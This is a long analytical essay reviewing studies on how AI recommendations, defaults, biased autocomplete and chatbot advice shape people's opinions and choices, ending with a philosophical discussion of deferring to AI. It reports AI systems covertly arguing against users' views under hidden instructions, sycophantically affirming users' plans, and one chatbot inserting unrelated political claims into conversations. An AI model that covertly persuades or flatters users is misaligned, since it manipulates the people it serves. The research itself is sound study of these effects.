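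*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares how decisions changed in these cases with how they changed in high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. Release without money bail became about 50% more common for low and moderate risks. Part of this increase may have come from better information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in cases near the cut-off for high risk. Lenient bail also became about 15 percentage points more common for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the software.

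Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant offended. This fits the results, but the recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they felt they should respect lawmakers' wishes. Judges also had to give a reason for overruling it, which made following it slightly easier. The study is good evidence that a recommendation can do more than convey information, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing blame.

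A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were incarcerated, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright looked at the first bail decision, and some people released without money bail might otherwise have paid bail and gone home. As with organ donation, a large change in one step of a process can have a much smaller effect on the final outcome.

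Elections provide another test because they make a visible mistake worse for a judge without making the software more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who offended or missed court changed little. The model predicts this pattern, although judges might also become harsher before an election for reasons unrelated to the software.

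Another assumption of the model is that people blame someone more for overruling a tool than for following it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans to imagine deciding a malpractice case in which a cancer patient was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

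| Dose the patient received | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For each dose, the doctor who had followed the AI scored 0.42 higher. The treatment and the harm were the same, so the difference comes from the AI's advice. The difference is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Results in Germany were less consistent. Following the AI made a clear difference among 248 doctors only when the dose was non-standard, and among members of the public only when it was standard. The experiment supports the assumption about blame, at least in the United States, but it doesn't show whether blame changes how doctors treat patients.

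Even if people comply for fear of blame, their decisions may not be worse. In the worked example, the judge's evidence was worth acting on. But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) reports that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' decisions to overrule it were no better than random. Some extra pressure to comply could improve such judges' decisions, but it would be a poor way to do so, because it also discourages the minority who have good reasons to disagree.

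Designing recommendations around what people already know may work better. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this with 1,083 people who each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, and that every applicant for an engineering job was good, but they didn't know the applicant's personality type. The algorithm knew the type but not the role. Without advice, participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time. With an algorithm that gave its best guess for each personality type, they were right 76.2% of the time, about as often as the algorithm would have been on its own. With one that based its guess for each type only on applicants for other jobs, they were right 81.6% of the time.

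Participants overruled this last algorithm more often than the first, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7%. They also did better, because they could easily tell when its advice didn't apply. Another version of the first algorithm gave no advice for two of the five personality types, and its users were right 78.8% of the time. Nobody in the experiment faced blame for overruling the algorithm, so this doesn't test the model of the judge. But it does suggest that a tool can help by giving no advice when the user knows more.

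### Options that never appear

Someone who dislikes a default can usually see that there is an alternative, but a user may not know when an assistant has left an option off a list.

Suppose the woman with the job offer asks for flats in the new city, and the assistant shows her three of the 40 it found. She compares the three carefully and picks the best, but she might have preferred one of the 37 she didn't see. She may think the housing market limited her choice, when it was the assistant's selection that did. Her careful comparison may even make her more confident that she has chosen well.

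A short list can still help her. Suppose she would value the best of the 40 flats at 9 and the best of the three at 7. She loses 2 by using the list, but if she would give up more than 2 to avoid reading the other 37 descriptions, she is still better off with it. She can't make this comparison herself, because she doesn't know about the flat worth 9. If the assistant wrote that it had found 40 flats and left out those above £1,200 a month, instead of just heading the list "Your options", she could at least judge whether that rule was sensible.

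Earlier sections described language models that leave out established brands, and a model of conversation in which an assistant gains by hiding options from users who assume there are no others. There is less evidence about how omissions affect people's decisions. Albright describes Hausman's study of software that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to help decide whether to detain immigrants. After the agency stopped the software from recommending release, the release rate fell by 50%. Officers could still release people, and sometimes did. But the agency also changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the missing recommendation.

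People may also neglect an option that is still in front of them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. They did so much less often when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. Offering money for accuracy made them a little more willing to decline, but it didn't weaken the effect of AI advice. Declining less often is reasonable if the advice is good, but wrong advice gives people an answer when it would have been better to wait or find out more.

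None of this directly measures the effect of a short list. An experiment could give some people an assistant's list and others the full range of options, then show the first group what was missing and ask whether they wanted to change their choice. The share who switched would show how often the omission had mattered to them.

### Agents that choose for people

When a user asks an AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks by itself, to book a flight or buy a printer, the agent sees the defaults and the user doesn't. The agent doesn't get tired or impatient, but a preselected box could still influence it. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight language models on a game that earlier researchers had given to people. Players choose between baskets of prizes that are worth different amounts. The number of each prize in a basket is hidden, but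 players can pay to reveal some of the numbers first. In one experiment, half of the games began by offering a default, the basket with the most prizes in total.

People ended up with that basket 51% of the time when the game didn't offer it as the default and 88% of the time when it did. Most of the models chose it about as often as people did when there was no default. When the game offered it as the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it around 90% of the time.

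Taking the default was a good policy in this game because the researchers had chosen a basket that was usually good. A player choosing at random would earn 150 points and a perfect player about 184. With the default on offer, people's average score rose from 161 to 175 and GPT-4o's from 163 to 180. The models did well by accepting the default without much checking.

The models did worse when the help was less reliable. In another experiment, the game began by suggesting a basket that the researchers had picked at random and revealing its most plentiful prize. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models between 62% and 99%. In games without suggestions, GPT-4o had matched people's score of 171. With an early suggestion, people scored 172 and no model scored more than 159.

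Models sometimes switched to a worse basket when the suggestion came after they had already chosen one, though o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted these late suggestions less often than people did. Models remained sensitive to nudges even when asked to reason step by step or shown examples of how people had played.

All eight models are old, and newer ones are much more capable, so these percentages may not describe the agents people use today. But the problem may not have gone away. Reasoning models were not sensitive to gain and loss wording in a study from the previous section, yet o3-mini, also a reasoning model, took the default in every game. A game about baskets is also simpler than a real shop, where a seller may have designed the defaults to make money.

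Users may find it hard to notice when an agent is easily swayed by defaults. Someone who books her own flight has a chance to see that the airline has preselected insurance, but if an agent books it for her, she may see only the final price. A seller who finds a default that works on one model can also use it on everyone whose agent runs on that model. Developers could test for this by giving an agent the same products and instructions several times and changing only which option is preselected. If the agent's choice changes with the preselected option, it is following the seller's default.

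## Suggested text and advice: effects on attitudes and actions

An AI assistant can also suggest words for a person to use when she explains what she thinks. Suppose the woman with the job offer starts an email to a friend with "I think I'm going to", and her email program suggests "take it, because the pay is so much better". Whether she accepts the suggestion or types her own words, she has read a reason for taking the job while working out what to say about it.

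### Autocomplete that takes a side

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested how biased writing suggestions affect people's opinions. Their two experiments, published in Science Advances in March, involved 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance. Participants wrote a short essay on a public issue in an app that worked like an ordinary word processor. As some of them typed, a language model that the researchers had told to favour one side suggested phrases of about 24 words. Participants could accept these with the tab key.

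Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal. When the participant typed "In my view", the model continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion presents a disputed legal claim as fact, in the participant's own voice.

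In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote without help, some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of the tests, and a third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey about testing, with unrelated questions mixed in to disguise its purpose. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that those who had suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

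An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved a little, or that half the people moved a full point and the rest didn't move. The second experiment could track individuals better because the researchers had asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the position suggested, while people who wrote alone did not.

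Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings have helped against misinformation.

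The warnings may have failed because they were about the source, while the suggestions contained arguments. Someone who learns that a program was told to oppose the death penalty still has its argument about cruel punishment to consider, and the program's bias doesn't make that argument weaker. The suggestions were an emphasis frame, so she should conclude that they left out the arguments on the other side, but the warning doesn't supply those arguments.

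About 30% of the people who were offered suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, yet the shift appeared among them too. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these people chose to accept none. Those who already liked standardised tests may have had plenty to say and ignored the suggestions, and we can't tell without a measure of their earlier opinions.

### Why writing might change a mind

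The experiments extend a project that Maurice Jakesch began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, which AIhub covered in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither of the new experiments was designed to identify the mechanism. The results still favour some explanations over others.

People may persuade themselves by writing. Someone whose essay supports testing more strongly than she does may adjust her opinion to remove the conflict, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. Or she may treat the essay as evidence of what she thinks, which they call self-perception. Either would explain why suggestions had more effect than a list of arguments. But the suggestions also kept appearing while people were looking for something to say, whereas people read the list once, before they began. The two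 conditions therefore differed in when people saw the arguments as well as in what they did with them.

Another possibility is that the suggestions made one side's arguments come to mind first when people answered the survey. This fits the shift among people who accepted none of them. It also fits the warnings' failure, since people don't forget an argument when they learn that it came from a biased program.

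A user might also take a suggested phrase as a sign of what most people would write. Sher and McKenzie describe this kind of inference, and it would be reasonable if the tool were neutral and had learned from other people's writing. But a warning that the tool was biased should have undermined the inference, and the warning made no measurable difference. Perceived consensus is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shift, unless people ignored the warning. Telling people about the bias afterwards also failed to undo the shift, which counts against self-perception in a similar way. Someone who has just learned that a biased program suggested her sentences has good reason not to treat them as evidence of her own opinion.

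Researchers could separate the effect of writing from that of prominence by asking one group to use the model's phrases in an essay and another to copy them out as a typing exercise. If both groups' attitudes shifted equally, prominence would be enough to explain the shift.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Neither experiment tested this precaution, though it sounds sensible.

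### Slanted facts and a flattering tone

Autocomplete mixes information with the act of writing. A preregistered experiment in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) studied information alone, and the tone in which an assistant delivers it, using the topic of ranked-choice voting. In this system, voters rank the candidates. If no candidate has a majority, the last-placed candidate drops out and that candidate's votes pass to the voters' next choices.

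Participants learned about ranked-choice voting through an AI search tool. The information it returned either favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone, which made four groups. Both tones appeared on each side, so comparing everyone who got favourable information with everyone who got unfavourable information shows the effect of the slant, not the tone. The slant strongly affected people's opinions of ranked-choice voting, and the tone had a smaller effect of its own.

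In this experiment, sycophancy refers to the assistant's tone. An assistant can flatter someone while giving her facts that count against her opinion, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant agrees with whatever the user believes.

People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the tone. We should hope for this, since someone who knows nothing about a voting system ought to change her opinion after reading about it. The only problem here was that she read one side. People inclined to assume that machines are accurate and objective were, unsurprisingly, more affected by the slant. Oddly, people who trusted AI more beforehand were less affected. Perhaps they had used it more and knew its weaknesses, but this is a guess, because the researchers could not assign trust at random.

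### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments the researchers chose the topic, so everyone in the relevant groups saw the slanted text. Outside them, someone may use an assistant for months without mentioning the death penalty. A company that wanted to influence her views on it would have to wait for the subject to come up or have the assistant raise it unprompted. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people soon noticed.

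For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other features of commercial assistants, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction over the same period. One of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

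| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the full three-question measure. On the imaginary vote, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

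Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to make its argument. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it is relevant to conversations about jobs, money and AI, and they had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the argument. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

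The averages in the table include people who never saw the argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided the overall effect by the extra share of people whom the instruction exposed to at least one argument for the assigned side, which was 51 percentage points:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't meet the argument. The open conversation was still about five times as effective, so rarity explains only part of the gap. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. More exposure of this kind didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the topic later met the argument more than twice as often as people whose conversations had offered few, but their opinions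 moved no further.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, while a covert argument might have been weeks old. Velez and colleagues had separately tested how long such effects last by paying people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that, or 60%, remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

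Secrecy did not make up for the covert chatbot's disadvantages. People could easily tell that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, but it still influenced them, just as the autocomplete suggestions influenced people who had been warned.

Naaman worries that a widely used model could decide an election by shifting as few as 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this would be hard to do with hidden instructions in ordinary conversation, though a one-point shift could matter in a close race. The experiment may have overstated the effect, because basic income was an easy topic on which to change minds and the researchers paid people to chat. It may also have understated the effect, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only adding an instruction.

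The result is less reassuring about advice that people ask for. Someone who asks whether to take a job has raised the subject herself and wants to discuss it at length, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. Her conversation is closer to the open one in that respect, although the assistant may not be trying to persuade her of anything.

### Trusted advisers and unchanged donations

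In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The researchers gave the AI and human advisers similar instructions and didn't ask either to favour giving or keeping the money.

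People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91), both large differences by the usual benchmarks. The AI also wrote more, averaging 525 words compared with 65 from the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations.

The donations hardly differed, however.

| Adviser | Average donation |
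|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

With about 140 people making the decision in each group, chance could easily explain these differences. But this is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect on generosity. We calculate from the reported test that the true difference between AI advice and no advice could plausibly be anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more. The data are only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice makes no difference as under the alternative the researchers tested. The evidence that AI and human advice lead to the same donations is somewhat stronger, with a ratio of 5.2.

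One likely reason for the small effect is that the AI usually agreed with people. It affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. If an adviser encourages both generous and cautious people to give what they already planned, the average donation will stay the same. The advice might still make people surer of their plans, but donation amounts don't measure that. People also rated advisers who agreed with them, whether AI or human, as less manipulative.

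When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested a sum about 64% of the time, and its average suggestion was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Someone who had only tested the model alone would have expected it to push people hard towards giving, which is a reason for caution about any study that infers a model's influence on users this way. The result also shows that a model's agreement with users can keep its own leaning from reaching them. But Pradhan and colleagues found that models don't always agree with users, so we can't count on this with every subject.

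### Advice that changed spending more than beliefs

Advice can change what people do without changing their beliefs about the world. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied this among about 4,000 Americans, using the topic of inflation. Economists have long found that people's spending responds less to the inflation they expect than standard models predict. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that many people don't know what to do about the inflation they expect. Someone who expects prices to rise faster could buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move savings out of a bank account, but may do none of these.

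They randomly assigned people to four groups. One group learned what inflation had recently been, one talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving, one did both, and one did neither. The information was meant to change what people expected, and the conversation to change what they did about it. What matters here is the pass-through from beliefs to actions:

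pass-through = change in spending / change in expected inflation

In a hypothetical example, news about prices makes people expect inflation to be 2 percentage points higher. Without advice, they plan to spend $20 more a month to buy things before prices rise, so the pass-through from expected inflation to planned spending is $10 per point. After talking to an assistant that recommends caution, people who get the same news expect the same inflation but plan to spend $10 less a month, so the pass-through is −$5 per point.

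In the experiment, people mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The conversation barely changed people's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of it, or their grasp of economic concepts.

A researcher who had measured only those factual beliefs would have concluded that the assistant had almost no influence. The belief "I should cut back" is different because it requires a judgement about what to do in view of the facts. Higher inflation gives a family with spare savings a reason to replace its old fridge soon, while a family whose wages are lagging has reason to wait. An assistant that recommends cutting back to nearly everyone will suit the second family better. The users' questions may have invited this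 advice, since someone who asks about her budget has already framed inflation as a problem of making ends meet.

People who talked to the AI spent up to five minutes thinking about their finances, but the study had no group that spent that time thinking alone or reading ordinary budgeting tips. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the reflection rather than the advice.

### Opinions, actions and the push behind them

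These experiments differ in what they measured, when they measured it, and whether the researchers had told the AI to take a side.

| Experiment | Did researchers request a slant? | Outcome | When measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Yes | Opinion | After the essay | Nearly half a point out of five |
| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Yes | Opinion | After the search | Strong for slant, smaller for tone |
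| Velez and colleagues, covert | Yes | Opinion | After eight weeks | 0.05 points out of five |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Yes | Opinion | Straight after the conversation | 0.49 points out of five |
| Maier and colleagues | No | Donation from a possible prize | Straight after the conversation | No clear difference |
| Gorodnichenko and Heil | Apparently not | Planned and actual spending | Plans after the conversation, spending later | Changed response to expected inflation |

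AI may change what people say without changing what they do, because ticking a different box takes no effort. Velez and colleagues found such a gap. People in the covert group said they were less willing to keep using the chatbot than people in the control group, by 0.14 points out of five, but they sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. This isn't a clean test, because the researchers paid participants to chat.

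But unlike the opinion experiments, the donation experiment measured a costly choice and used an AI that nobody had told to push people in any direction. Either difference could explain the null result. Text that does push people in one direction often changes their choices. Niu, Wang and colleagues found that fundraising letters written by AI raised donations about as much as letters written by people. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports that politically slanted models changed both participants' opinions and how they divided a budget. More people chose to buy a product after reading wrongly positive AI summaries of its reviews. The University of Bayreuth (2026) describes an experiment in which fewer people chose the better investment provider when a chatbot recommended the worse one. The lack of a push therefore seems to explain the unchanged donations better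 than a general resistance to acting on AI advice does.

Niu and colleagues also found that the letters stopped raising donations once readers knew that AI had been involved. By contrast, telling people about the bias in autocomplete didn't change its effect on them. A reader may feel less moved by an appeal for help if no person wrote it, but an argument about the death penalty doesn't depend on who makes it.

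Spending did change, even though it also costs people real money and the advice about it was apparently as ordinary as the advice about donations. The spending assistant favoured cutting back with most people, whereas the one in the donation experiment mostly affirmed what each person already planned. An assistant's unrequested advice may therefore have little effect on average behaviour when it affirms each user's plans, and more when it is the same for everyone. To test this, researchers could repeat the donation experiment with some advisers told to agree, some told to recommend the same sum to everybody and some given neither instruction, and ask people for a second donation a month later.

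## What it means to delegate a judgement

In the experiment on inflation, people talked to an assistant and then decided for themselves how much to spend. They could have relied on it less by having it only add up their bills, or more by letting it move their savings. The woman with the job offer has a similar choice. She could use a tool in any of five ways.

| Relation | What she does | What she still has to judge |
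|---|---|---|
| Using an instrument | Subtracts the rent from the pay on a calculator | Everything except the sum |
| Offloading a subtask | Asks an assistant to look up rents and moving costs | How much those costs matter, and whether to go |
| Taking advice | Asks what it recommends and why, and weighs its reasons with her own | Whether its reasons are good, and whether to go |
| Deferring | Takes the job because the assistant recommends it | Whether to trust it on this question |
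| Delegating | Tells the assistant to settle the matter and reply to the employer | Whether to hand the decision over, and with what instructions |

Delegating a judgement means letting another person or a tool settle a question that one would otherwise have to judge oneself. Deference means believing or doing something because a source says so, rather than because of one's own assessment of the reasons. Cognitive offloading means giving a tool a defined subtask, such as looking up rents, while keeping control of the reasoning.

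Deference and delegation often go together, but either can happen alone. Someone who overhears an assistant's advice to a friend and acts on it has deferred without delegating anything. Two brothers who toss a coin to decide who gets their mother's piano have delegated the decision, though neither believes the result shows who should have it.

*Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) describes delegation as a transfer of power and a loss of control. Candrian and Scherer report that people tend to delegate too little to other people. In their studies, people were more willing to hand a decision to AI than to a person, especially when the decision involved losses. Explaining how the decision would be made increased delegation to people but not to AI.

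All five relations can occur in one conversation. The woman might ask about rents, then for an opinion, and then for a letter of acceptance. She types into the same box each time, so she may not notice when she starts following the advice without weighing it.

### Hard cases

Few people check a calculator's subtraction. They believe the answer because the display shows it, which counts as deference by the definition above. But they haven't delegated a judgement, because a rule determines what £3,300 minus £1,200 is. They can also catch some mistakes without redoing the calculation. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that if exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong, although it may be only slightly out. Yet a total that is out by thousands can look plausible.

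A satnav follows a rule, such as finding the fastest route. A driver who wants the fastest route has delegated only the calculation. But if a driver would rather take the coast road, or avoid a junction that frightens her, whoever set speed as the default has made a small judgement for her. She can leave the route at any point, but that helps only if she knows of an alternative.

A patient who gets a second opinion on an operation but can't assess the medical evidence has to defer to doctors about her chances of surviving. She can still decide for herself whether a few more years of life are worth months of pain. If the two doctors disagree about her chances, she can't defer to both, so she has to judge which of them to trust.

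The hardest case is when the assistant drafts the criteria and the user makes the decision. Suppose the woman asks how to compare the two cities, and the assistant suggests scoring each from 1 to 5 on pay, career prospects and housing. She fills in the scores herself.

| | Current city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 3 | 5 |
| Career prospects | 3 | 4 |
| Housing | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |

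The new city wins by a point. If she added a row for time with her father and gave the current city 5 and the new one 1, the current city would win 15 to 12. Judgement includes deciding what matters in a case, and she left that to the assistant when she used its list. She therefore did more than take advice, even though she chose every score and will make the final decision.

Parsons (2026), in *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought*, uses "stabilizing" to mean deciding which suggestions will constrain the rest of one's reasoning. Parsons thinks people do this badly when an AI's suggestions become binding without anyone explicitly adopting them, as happened here. The same draft would have been advice if the woman had assessed the criteria by reading the list, asking herself what was missing and adding her father. Nobody could tell from the finished table whether she had assessed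 them.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) gives a military example. A commander tells an AI agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks, and asks which one. The agent works out which sensors to consult and which conflicting readings to trust, then reports a probable answer with its reasoning. The commander still gives the order, but Davidovic argues that when an agent does the interpreting, human judgement in that part of the process becomes ineffectual. Final human approval is therefore a poor test of whether someone has delegated a judgement. A better test is to list the questions that somebody had to settle along the way and ask who settled each one.

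### Reckoning and judgement

Some people would object that nobody can delegate a judgement to a tool, because tools calculate and do not judge. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known early case for this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him that people confided in it. Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by computation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He thought judgement draws on what people learn from having a body, a childhood and other people to depend on. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought judges know nothing that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum disagreed, but his main conclusion was moral. He held that people ought not to give legal or psychiatric decisions to a computer, even if it could make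 them.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. He used "reckoning" for manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement, for Smith, requires being directed towards the world itself, telling things from representations of them and the actual from the possible and the impossible, and caring about these differences because something is at stake. An assistant that only reckons could compare rents correctly using an advertisement for a flat that no longer exists, and nothing would be at stake for it if the woman arrived to find the flat gone. Smith did not claim that only humans could ever judge, and he regarded judgement as an ideal that people often fall short of.

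The woman could reply that if the assistant's recommendations turn out well more often than her own decisions, she has no reason to mind that it doesn't care about her father. She could add that a bored careers adviser may not care about him either.

I find this reply mostly convincing about the quality of the answers. Smith's conditions could still help to predict performance, since anyone who cares whether a flat exists is more likely to check. But we can test how often the assistant checks without first settling whether it cares. The contrast between rules and judgement has also become less clear in practice. The Prindle Institute quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude: "We generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". This describes Anthropic's aim, but doesn't show that Claude meets Smith's conditions.

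People can delegate a judgement to something that doesn't judge, as the brothers did with the coin. Whether they should depends partly on how good the answers are.

### The argument for deferring

If the assistant's answers are better than hers, the woman has an argument for simply accepting them:

1. I want the answer that is best by my own standards.
2. The assistant finds that answer more often than I do.
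3. If I mix my own view with the assistant's, I will find that answer less often than if I just accept what it recommends.
4. So I should let its answer replace mine.

The argument draws on Raz's account of authority, which was mainly about law and politics. On this account, an authority is legitimate for a person if she acts better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Its directive then replaces her own assessment of those reasons, instead of being one more reason to weigh. In Raz's example, two people ask an arbitrator to settle their dispute, and the arbitrator considers the reasons on both sides and rules. If one of them then weighs the ruling against those same reasons, she counts them twice, and the dispute is no nearer to being settled.

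Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to beliefs, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies it to machines. Lange uses "AI Preemptionism" for the view that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. A system is a recognised authority only if it is much better placed than the user to answer questions in its field and she correctly believes that it can help her. Lange rejects preemptionism but grants that the argument from a track record is very appealing.

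Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the woman faces many yes-or-no questions. The assistant is right 90% of the time, she is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then

both are right: 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

both are wrong: 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

only the assistant is right: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

only she is right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%

If she always accepts the assistant's answer, she is right 90% of the time. This drops to 80% if she tries to be fair to both views by siding with herself in a random half of their disagreements. She is then right in the 63% of cases where they agree on the right answer and in half of the 34% where they disagree.

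But she weighed it badly. The assistant is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, so if she knew this and weighed the two views properly, she would side with it every time. In this example, weighing all the evidence correctly gives the same result as replacing her answer with the assistant's.

They come apart when she knows something that the assistant doesn't. Take 100 decisions. In 80 of them the assistant has all the relevant facts, and it gets 76 right. In the other 20 she has private information, such as how much she would miss her father, and the assistant gets only 14 right. Its overall record is still 90%. Suppose that she alone would get 52 of the 80 right and 18 of the 20, so that her own record is still 70%. If she overrules the assistant only in those 20 cases, the result is

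76 + 18 = 94 right

This is better than either of them could do alone, but it depends on her recognising which cases are which. Suppose she wrongly thinks she has special knowledge in another 20 cases, chosen at random from the 80. The assistant would have got 19 of those right and she gets 13, so the total falls to 88, and she would have done better to defer every time. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse by overruling an algorithm than they would have done by deferring to it.

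She could also tell the assistant what she knows and ask again. That works well for a fact such as her father's age, but less well for something she has never put into words. For example, she may only find out how much she would miss him by thinking about leaving.

### Preemption or total evidence

Lange's alternative to preemptionism is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is a strong reason that the user adds to her own. Lange turns this into a rule. The user should defer by default, but withhold or revisit her deference in four situations:

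- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not consider.

Lange argues that preemptionism is riskier with AI than with human experts. A user may assume that a successful AI system has already taken her reasons into account. The system also gives fewer signs that it might be wrong than a person who hesitates or sounds unsure. And if she discards her own reasons in favour of an answer given without reasons, she has no grounds of her own for believing it.

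The two views differ less in practice than their names suggest. Under Lange's rule, as under preemptionism, the user defers when none of the four exceptions applies. Preemptionists can also accept that evidence of bias is a reason to stop treating a system as an authority. The views differ most over the last exception. In the example of the 100 decisions, a user who applies that exception well gains four points, and one who applies it too often loses two.

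A user can also have private information about the tool. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who puts the chance of rain at 50% and expects to be offered a bet on it. An AI system will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She is sure that the system is underconfident, and that it always rains when the forecast is 60% and never when it is 40%. If she must either rely on her own estimate or let the system bet for her, she should let it bet, whatever the price of the bet.

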